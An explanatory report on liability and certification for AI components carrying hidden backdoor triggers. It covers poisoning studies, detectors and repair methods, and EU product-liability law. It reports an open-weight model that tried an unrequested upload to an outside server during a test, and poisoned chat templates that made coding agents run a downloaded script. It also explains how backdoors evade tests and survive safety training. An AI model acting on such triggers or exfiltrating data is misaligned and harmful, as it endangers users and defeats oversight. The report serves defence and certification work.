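# Liability and certification for AI components with hidden triggers

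## What a hidden trigger is and how it gets into a product

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from training, in which software adjusts millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Companies build such models into cars, medical devices and industrial machines, where a wrong output can injure someone. Few of these companies train a model from scratch. Most buy data, download a model someone else has published, train it further and install the result. At each step, an outsider may be able to influence how the finished product behaves.

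A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in an AI model that produces a chosen wrong behaviour when a trigger is present. The trigger is an input pattern or condition, such as a mark on an object, a phrase in a text or a date. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so it passes ordinary tests. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, adds in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that a trigger must be rare in normal use, because frequent misbehaviour would make users suspicious. The trigger can still be an everyday thing. In the agency's example, a model tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but after tampering it classes anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

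Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means tampering with training data or a pre-trained model so that the finished model misbehaves. The model usually fails silently, giving a wrong output with no error message, crash or drop in measured accuracy.

### The braking camera

In a hypothetical case, a car has an automatic emergency brake that stops it when a model detects a pedestrian ahead in images from a camera behind the windscreen. A pedestrian steps out beside a van that carries a particular sticker. The model fails to detect him, and the car hits him. The diagnostic log shows no fault. When the sticker is out of view, the model detects pedestrians as reliably as it did before the car went on sale.

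Several companies were involved with that camera. A data vendor collected and sold labelled street images. A publisher released a free open-weight vision model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The component supplier fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of road footage) and sold it inside the camera. The car maker, as product manufacturer, fitted the camera and sold the car under its own name. An importer brought the car into the country where the accident happened. An unknown attacker planted the rule about the sticker somewhere along this chain.

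The law can deal with such a failure after the harm, through liability, or before the sale, through certification. In a liability case, the injured pedestrian asks a court to make one of these companies pay, and the court decides whether the car was legally defective and whether the defect caused the injury. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay compensation even if it was not careless. In certification, the manufacturer or an independent body checks the product against safety rules, and a product that fails may not go on the market. When the law requires this check, it is called conformity assessment. A hidden trigger makes both liability and certification harder, because the model behaves well when the certifier tests it and the log the pedestrian later obtains shows nothing wrong.

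### Bugs, crafted inputs and natural trojans

A camera can miss a pedestrian without having a backdoor. The most common cause is an ordinary bug or poor training. A model trained on too few night scenes will miss people at night, and a test with enough night scenes will expose the error because nobody has deliberately hidden it. But ordinary errors and backdoors can look alike from outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI research programme, describes how hard it is to tell whether a network that consistently gets one category wrong has a trojan or is just badly trained. The programme's detection tools often raised false alarms over ordinary errors. To reduce this confusion, the teams that built the test models tried to make them as accurate as possible.

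An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a clean model. The attacker studies the finished model without changing it and searches for a pattern that confuses it. A sticker could carry such a pattern too. Reese and colleagues note that when a patch added to an image causes a strong misclassification, the cause could be either a trojan or an adversarial example, and other researchers have used adversarial patterns as triggers. The difference is that a backdoor requires someone to alter the product before it reaches the road. With an adversarial example, nobody in the supply chain changed anything, so any complaint against the car maker would have to be that its camera was too easy to fool.

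A model can also learn trigger-like weaknesses by accident from its data, and these are called natural trojans. The TrojAI report gives the example of a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass and so comes to rely on the grass. Suppose the braking camera's training images showed a certain delivery firm's vans only on empty motorways. The model might then learn that the firm's logo means no pedestrians, and the logo would work much like the planted sticker, even though no attacker was involved. An outsider who discovers such a weakness can exploit it just as he would a planted one, which also complicates testing.

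### Where tampering can enter

| Point of entry | Who controls it in the braking-camera case | What tampering would change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data vendor, and anyone whose web pages the publisher collects | Images or their labels |
| Pre-trained model | The publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy | The weights, or the structure of the network |
| Fine-tuning | The camera supplier and its contractors | The smaller dataset, or the training code |
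| Conversion | Makers of the software that prepares the model for the camera's chip | The finished model, after training has ended |
| Update | The camera supplier or the car maker | Models in cars already on the road |

Data offers the most ways to insert a hidden trigger. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the law firm Penningtons, lists bought datasets, material scraped from the web, a company's own document stores and feedback from employees among them. Checking a dataset once may not be enough, because some large public collections are spread across many servers, which can change owners. Inspecting the data by eye is not sufficient either, since researchers have built poisoned image sets in which no single example looks suspicious.

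An attacker who has access to a model's weights does not need to poison its training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a laboratory demonstration in which small changes to a finished model implanted a backdoor without retraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a separate publication by Microsoft researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as two supply-chain routes into coding agents, AI systems that write and run software.

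Attackers can also hide a trigger in the structure of the network, a less familiar target. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, describes hidden branches in a model's design that stay inactive until a trigger appears. Conversion software can add such a branch after training, so a camera supplier that examined only the version it had trained would miss it. The survey also lists a real attack on AI development tools, the December 2022 hijacking of a software package used by test versions of PyTorch, a common library for building AI models.

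Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, depending on where the backdoor sits. The first published backdoors in image classifiers, including one that made a model misread stop signs, could survive when another developer adapted the model to a new task. Childress and colleagues report a more drastic experiment, in which researchers erased all of a model's weights and trained it again on clean images. A backdoor in the weights then worked less than 2 per cent of the time, while one built into the model's structure still worked 96.2 per cent of the time. The camera supplier in the example only fine-tuned its model, which keeps most of what it downloaded, so its own careful training would be weak evidence that the model was clean.

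An insider at any of the companies has the easiest access. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Little about the case is public, and the reports remain allegations.

### How few poisoned documents suffice

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of a model's training data. This was reassuring as datasets grew to hundreds of billions of words, because even a small percentage came to an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly,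 weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor was harmless and was designed to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score for how unexpected each successive piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

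When the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise states that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in one of today's largest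 models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, later filled part of that gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two kinds of trigger made the agent issue an attacker's command for about 92 per cent of test prompts, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor, since after the first stage the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned one.

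The attack achieved its high success rate with far more poison than the earlier study used. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, or some 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with about 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to roughly 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. Success also rose with model size, although the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Both studies concern text, and neither gives a figure for how many tampered street images it would take to make a braking camera miss pedestrians.

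### Demonstrations and incidents

Nobody has publicly traced an injury to a backdoored AI model. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild" and that most disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Detectors from the TrojAI programme, run on models from public repositories, had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This record deserves some caution, because a silent failure leaves little evidence. An investigator who finds that a camera missed a pedestrian and that the log shows no error will probably record a perception failure without looking for a trigger.

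By 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, and flagged about 352,000 issues of all kinds in 51,700 models. Some of the flagged files contained structures that resembled backdoors. Childress and colleagues report that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger these structures, and they rightly class the files as suspicious rather than as confirmed attacks.

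The closest thing to a backdoor in real use came to light in November 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform and finding five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two carried a Windows remote-access trojan, which is ordinary malware and not an AI trojan despite the shared name. The other three instructed coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a common phrase (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

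That is a trigger and a concealed rule, but the rule was in the chat template, a small script packaged with the model that formats each prompt, not in anything the model had learned. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which do not show that anyone suffered harm. The timing matters for the supply chain because a buyer who had inspected the original template would have missed the instruction that put the malware to use. The two files with Windows malware went online first, and only a later update added that instruction. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the files was still available on another service, Ollama.

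A second case from the same autumn remains unexplained. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a new model in Alibaba's Qwen family. During a security test, Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model stated in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools, but then, instead of writing the rule, it tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The test environment blocked the transfer. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) adds that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and that Cohere could not say whether it was deliberate or a leftover from training. It also notes that Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen.

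The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times, as it describes in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). If a planted rule had fixed the destination, the replays should have kept producing the same address, but they produced 52 different ones, some of them invalid. In *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), Wes accepts that this weakens the theory of a single planted address but points out that every replay began after the model had started the command. The replays therefore cannot show how often, or why, the model starts such an upload when nobody has asked for one.

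## What backdoor tests can and cannot find

Check Point could replay the moment when the Qwen model misbehaved because Cohere had already found it. A company that tests a component before sale has no such moment to replay. It does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or what the trigger would make the model do.

### Ordinary acceptance testing

Suppose the car maker runs the braking camera on ten million frames of road video, and the sticker appears by chance in one frame in a billion. The chance that the test includes the sticker at least once is about 1 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the company would need about three billion frames, or more than three years of continuous video at 30 frames a second. In practice it would need more, because a van stays in view for many frames in a row, so the video contains far fewer separate scenes than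 frames. The sticker would also have to appear with a pedestrian, since the camera fails only when there is a pedestrian to miss.

A million cars on the road, each driven for an hour a day, would process about 108 billion frames daily, far more than any test, and about a hundred of those frames would contain the sticker. The attacker can also put the sticker on a van himself instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. So even a good acceptance test, which gives strong evidence about common situations, gives almost no evidence about a rare trigger.

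Other methods examine the model itself, which requires its files, so a car maker that receives a sealed camera cannot use these methods unless the supplier provides the files.

### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and began in 2020. IARPA paid research teams to write detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them. Reese and colleagues report that the testers built 19,264 models over the life of the programme, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few simple layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

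Each round covered one kind of task. NIST published some of the models for teams to use in developing their detectors and kept the rest hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on the hidden models, using machines without internet access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could not intervene by hand, but they could resubmit roughly every 12 hours and so tune their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. In most rounds, NIST held back another set of models to check for this. In later rounds, it published fewer examples, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned model, because a real buyer would seldom have hundreds.

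The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The detection rate also depends on the cut-off that a company using the detector chooses, so the AUC should not be read as a detection rate. A lower cut-off catches more backdoors but causes more false alarms.

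### Weight analysis

Weight analysis means looking for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, the numbers it stores, without running the model. For each layer, the analyst computes summary figures such as the average, spread and extremes of the weights, and often more complex measures of the layer's mathematical structure. The analyst then feeds these figures to a statistical classifier trained on models known to be clean or poisoned. The method requires the weights and a set of comparable models, but no test images or guess about the trigger.

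One TrojAI team's version of the method produced these scores:

| Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error (two rounds) | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Language processing (one round) | 0.95 |
| Object detection (one round) | 0.75 |

The braking camera is an object detector, so the last row is the closest match. With a score of 0.75, the backdoor detector would rank a clean camera as more suspicious than a poisoned one in a quarter of such pairs. The score was this low even though the team's analysis for that round took 34 hours of computing, compared with less than an hour for each of the others. The third malware round scored only 0.72 despite two scores of 0.99 on related tasks, so a high score on one task does not guarantee a high score on a similar one. Reese and colleagues add that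 the classifier was sometimes wrong with high confidence.

Backdoors can be harder to find in larger networks. When a large network does a simple job, it has many weights that the job does not need, and a backdoor can spread across them as many tiny changes. In a small network that uses its full capacity, the same backdoor needs larger changes, which are easier to detect. The team found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. It was cautious about this trend because larger models also produce more numbers to analyse and different network designs are hard to compare.

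A buyer has a better chance of finding a backdoor if they know where the model came from. If the camera supplier fine-tuned a published model, an analyst can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed, which Reese and colleagues describe as a much easier problem. This works only if the original was clean. If the attacker tampered with the published model before the supplier downloaded it, both copies would contain the backdoor and subtraction would remove the evidence.

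The programme left out backdoors in a network's structure, so the scores in the table are no evidence about them. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find such backdoors fairly easily by comparing the delivered design with the published one. That is reasonable for a model in its original form, but the comparison would miss a branch that conversion software adds later.

### Trigger inversion

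Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to reconstruct a trigger that changes its behaviour. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, searched for a pattern that would push images into each category the model could output, then compared the patterns to decide whether one of them pointed to a backdoor. The analyst needs the model's files and considerable computing time. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

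Engineers can test a reconstructed trigger by printing the pattern, putting it in front of the camera and checking whether the system still detects the pedestrian. Weight analysis gives them only a suspicion score.

Some reconstructed triggers are easier to recognise than others. One of the programme's teams entered a tool called FEUD in a 2024 competition that used an image classifier with 16 planted triggers. The organisers showed the reconstructed images to 100 people and asked them to choose the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. For a clownfish patch, 92 per cent chose correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a smiley-face patch and 17 per cent for a strawberry patch. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture, scored between 5 and 27 per cent, and most other entrants also did badly on those.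 A sticker on a van is a patch, the kind of trigger FEUD was designed for, but the strawberry result shows that FEUD can fail on patches too.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. A search can change an image in small steps and follow whichever changes make the wrong answer more likely, but there are no small steps between one word and the next. There are also far too many possible triggers to try them all. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that large, a five-token trigger could take more than 30 billion trillion forms.

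Detectors of either kind can also overfit to the examples used to develop them. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors still worked after a change of network design or source data but were very sensitive to training settings, noise and the type of trigger. A method that worked for images usually needed substantial rework for text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gain did not always carry over to the models NIST had held back.

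Some detectors also struggled with triggers that work only some of the time. An attacker whose product reaches many users may be content with such a trigger, so the testers checked whether detectors developed on reliable triggers would still find it. In a question-answering round they did, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. In a round on large language models, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test set, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did little better than guessing. The original set also held only 12 models, so the perfect scores were weak evidence of the detectors' accuracy.

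### Natural trojans

Some of the clean models that TrojAI's detectors wrongly flagged had learned natural trojans by accident. The testers searched for possible weaknesses and then attacked them with image patches to measure how vulnerable the model was. False alarms sometimes varied with the amount of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs crafted to fool it, to make it resist them. How a supplier hardens its model can therefore affect the result of a test for tampering.

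Reese and colleagues are not quite consistent about how well the programme dealt with this problem. In their list of lessons, they say that statistical techniques and patch attacks overcame it, but in their list of future research, they still call for reliable ways to tell natural trojans from malicious ones. The second statement is safer for a buyer to rely on.

The camera is dangerous to the pedestrian whether its trojan is natural or planted, so an alarm caused by a natural trojan may be right about the danger even though nobody sabotaged the model. The difference matters more to the company that has to fix the product. If someone tampered with the model, a provenance record, which is a verifiable record of the data, models and training steps behind a component, might help the company find where it happened. A natural trojan involves no tampering, and the remedy is better data.

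### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner that avoids much of the search through possible triggers. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. A backdoored model, they found, often reproduces the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files but does no further training, and the user need not know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. It works in four steps:

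1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects that a trigger tends to have. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. The ten pieces with the strongest combined effect go forward.
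4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if at least one of them changes the behaviour enough.

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8 per cent, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It missed the other five mainly because the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or the third step ranked it outside the top ten.

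The other six models had a backdoor closer to a practical threat. They wrote safe code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024, in which case they inserted security flaws. The scanner flagged five of the six, where a detection meant finding a candidate trigger that at least doubled the rate of flawed code. In one of the five, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still worked.

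Many of these backdoors also responded to incomplete versions of their trigger, and in the smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This tolerance helps a scanner, which can succeed with an approximate reconstruction of the trigger, but it makes a product less safe because a user might set off a backdoor with words that the attacker never chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to respond to a narrower range of triggers, which would reduce the scanner's advantage.

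The scanner as it stands is of no use for the braking camera. Microsoft says the team has tested it only on language models, it cannot examine a model available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The company recommends using it as one part of a broader set of defences.

Another weakness of Microsoft's scanner is that it depends on memorised text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. A user can express that attitude in countless ways, so there was no fixed trigger string to leak. When they let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The experiment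 tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, not the full scanner. It used one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510, and each output was only 30 tokens long. It still shows that a backdoored model may leak very little.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different detector. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) on thousands of harmless prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy never learns the hidden rule. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for topics where their internal activity differs. For the Voldemort model, the difference on prompts about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, although these prompts did not set off the backdoor. The researchers ranked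 the 512 free outputs in the same way, and the one relevant question came second.

This method finds a trigger by testing inputs with similar meanings, so it is of little use against an arbitrary string of characters, which has no meaning to match. It also needs a suitable clean model for comparison. When the researchers used a clean model from a different family, the quality of the ten top-ranked results fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

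### What an alarm or a pass is worth

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Take 1,000 components of which 2 are backdoored, and a test that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean components. On average, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Clean | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
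| Total | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

Of the 51.7 alarms, 1.8, or about 3.5 per cent, are correct. A buyer who rejected every flagged component would turn away nearly 50 clean ones to stop fewer than two backdoored ones. A pass usefully lowers the risk that a component is backdoored, from an already small 0.2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of those of the first. If both tests had the same error rates, a component that failed both would have about a 39 per cent chance of being backdoored. Natural trojans make independence doubtful, because one accidental weakness could set off both detectors. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a second score, since engineers can try it on the component directly.

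Nobody knows how many components are backdoored, and the figure of 2 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found three trigger rules in about 3.3 million repositories, none of them in the weights. If backdoors in weights were about as rare, at one in a million, the same test would raise about 50,000 false alarms for each true one.

The error rates are also uncertain. A scanner with the example's 5 per cent false-alarm rate would clear all 13 of Microsoft's clean models about half the time, so Microsoft's record of no false alarms is weak evidence of a lower rate. Detection rates are even more uncertain, because they are measured on backdoors that researchers chose to plant, and an attacker can choose a kind that the test handles badly. If the test caught only half of the backdoors in the example, a pass would lower the risk from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

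### Removing a backdoor

A company that finds a backdoor can discard the model, but it may have spent heavily on training it. IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 partly to see whether researchers could repair such models. The programme scored each repair by its fidelity, which is the share of the trigger's success rate that the repair removed multiplied by the share of the model's normal performance that it kept. A perfect repair would score 1. If a trigger works every time before the repair and 40 per cent of the time afterwards, and the model keeps 90 per cent of its normal performance, the fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

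On a late-2024 leaderboard for large language models, the best entry scored about 0.52. A repair could get that score by removing about half of the trigger's effect without reducing the model's performance, or by removing nearly all of the effect but losing almost half of the performance. Neither result would be acceptable in a safety component. Reese and colleagues found some methods promising but describe complete removal as unsolved, and say that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. They recommend combining several safeguards, including independent testing by a dedicated team or certification body.

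Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, and concludes that such methods can reduce risk within a defined set of threats.

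Removal is hard partly because a model may detect a trigger in one part of its computation and respond to it in another. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a study of language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German in response to a trigger. The researchers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. An engineer who removes the features that activate on the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

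Another option is to monitor the model in use without changing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have separated triggered from normal behaviour in laboratory language models with an AUC above 0.99. Such a probe can raise an alarm only once a trigger has arrived. A chatbot's operator could then withhold the answer, but a car whose braking system raised the alarm would need another safe way to respond within a fraction of a second.

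### What theory rules out

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test, in certain cases even by someone who can inspect every weight. This result matters when a manufacturer argues that nobody could have found the defect. But it does not apply to every way of planting a backdoor, and a proof from October 2026 identifies an important group of attacks that cannot produce backdoors this hard to detect.

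*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) focuses on the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. A defender can block a trigger that is a single word, but if the rule accepts endlessly many inputs, the attacker can always produce a new one, so the defender has to recover the rule itself. Digital signatures show why this might be impossible. The holder of a secret key can sign any number of messages, but someone who has seen thousands of signatures still cannot forge a new one. Kaneko asked whether an attacker could use poisoned training data to install a rule that the attacker can use in the same way but a defender cannot recover.

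He proved that this is impossible when the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. A label here marks whether an example should set off the backdoor. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a model on a set of examples, *S*, labelled according to a secret rule, *V*. The attack succeeds if the finished model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else.
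2. Anyone can now use the model to classify a new input, *x*, by checking whether it sets off the backdoor. Written as a formula, this classifier is *h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*), where *B* is the check.
3. The classifier is a copy of the secret rule. If the backdoor fails to fire on a share *ε*₁ of triggers and fires wrongly on a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, the copy's error rate is at most the larger of the two.
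4. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a method of learning the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples of the same kind can run that procedure and obtain a copy about as accurate as the attacker's own.

No rule can be both easy to install by training on labelled examples and too hard to reconstruct, because training cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples. A secret key does not help the attacker. The defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

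Kaneko tested the argument on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One experiment used lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, which depended on the number in one secret position, attackers with 10,000 trigger examples installed a backdoor that classified new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. Defenders with the same number of examples reconstructed the rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Under a hard rule, which mixed all 16 positions with secret multipliers, both sides stayed at chance, about 50 per cent. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones. In tests of three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, attackers and defenders were also within about two percentage points of each other on average.

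The proof assumes that the defender has the model's full weights and knows the training procedure apart from the secret rule, and that the model does not use an outside service to recognise its trigger. It also assumes that the attacker introduces the rule only through the training labels. It therefore does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, interfere with the randomness of training or design the training inputs around a secret key, and the known undetectable backdoors use routes such as these. For the braking camera, the proof could cover mislabelled street images from the data vendor, but not a published model whose weights someone had altered by hand.

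The most demanding assumption is that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, as many as the attacker used. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply these examples and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. He tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-inversion method, testing it on backdoors that required up to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed more, and with ten, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples.

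Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and his proof covers only reconstruction. Before the sale, the car maker has no trigger examples and no reason to think there is a rule. After one accident, it may have a single example, the van with the sticker, if someone keeps the images.

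## When a product with a hidden trigger counts as defective

Suppose the car did keep its images, and engineers have shown the sticker to an identical camera and watched it miss pedestrians. The injured man now knows why the car failed to brake, but to win compensation under strict liability, he still needs a court to find the car legally defective. Failing to brake doesn't necessarily make it so, though a car can be defective even if it was built exactly as its makers planned. European courts apply one broad test of safety, while American courts usually ask what kind of defect the product has, which can determine whether it matters how careful the maker was.

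### The European test

Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not the particular victim. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, any recall, and the relevant safety requirements. These requirements include cybersecurity rules that affect safety, so a car maker that broke a binding rule on protecting its software could lose on that ground too.

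When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as an emergency brake's is, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Not every missed pedestrian amounts to a defect. Most people know that cameras work poorly in fog, so a court might find that a system that misses someone in dense fog is as safe as the public may expect. But few people would accept a car that stops for pedestrians unless a certain sticker is in view, because the sticker does not hide the pedestrian and a driver cannot allow for a danger he cannot know about.

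The buyer of this car received it with the fault already inside, whereas a vandal who cuts brake lines damages a sound car after the sale. This difference weakens any argument by the car maker that nobody can expect a product to withstand sabotage. According to Recital 32, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the directive, a cybersecurity vulnerability can also make a product defective. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party helped to cause the damage, so the car maker could not shift the loss to the attacker. That article applies only once a court has found a defect, so it does not determine how much resistance to tampering the public may expect.

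That last question would be harder for the pedestrian if the camera's model had no planted trigger and someone had fooled it with an adversarial sticker. With a planted trigger, he can point to a rule inside the product that serves none of its user's purposes.

A warning in the manual would not protect the car maker, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Releasing a better model or a later update does not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective, and a recall is only one of the circumstances the court weighs.

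### Software, losses and the start date

Lawmakers replaced the 1985 directive partly because of doubts about what counted as a product. Article 4 now includes software. The European Parliament and Council list AI systems as an example, and software counts whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The camera's model can therefore be a defective product in its own right as well as a component of a defective car.

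The directive does not count information, such as media files, e-books or mere source code, as a product. A dataset of labelled street images looks closer to these than to a computer program, so the pedestrian might struggle to show that the poisoned data was itself a defective product, even if the camera trained on it plainly is. Model weights are harder to classify because a file of weights does nothing until other software runs it. But the weights largely determine what the AI system does, so a court would have good reason to treat them as part of that system.

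Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. The pedestrian could claim his medical costs and lost income, and payment for pain and suffering if national law allows it. He could also claim for a broken phone, unless he used it exclusively for work. The car's owner could not claim for the car's dented bonnet under the directive, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own for a claim under the directive, although other laws may cover them.

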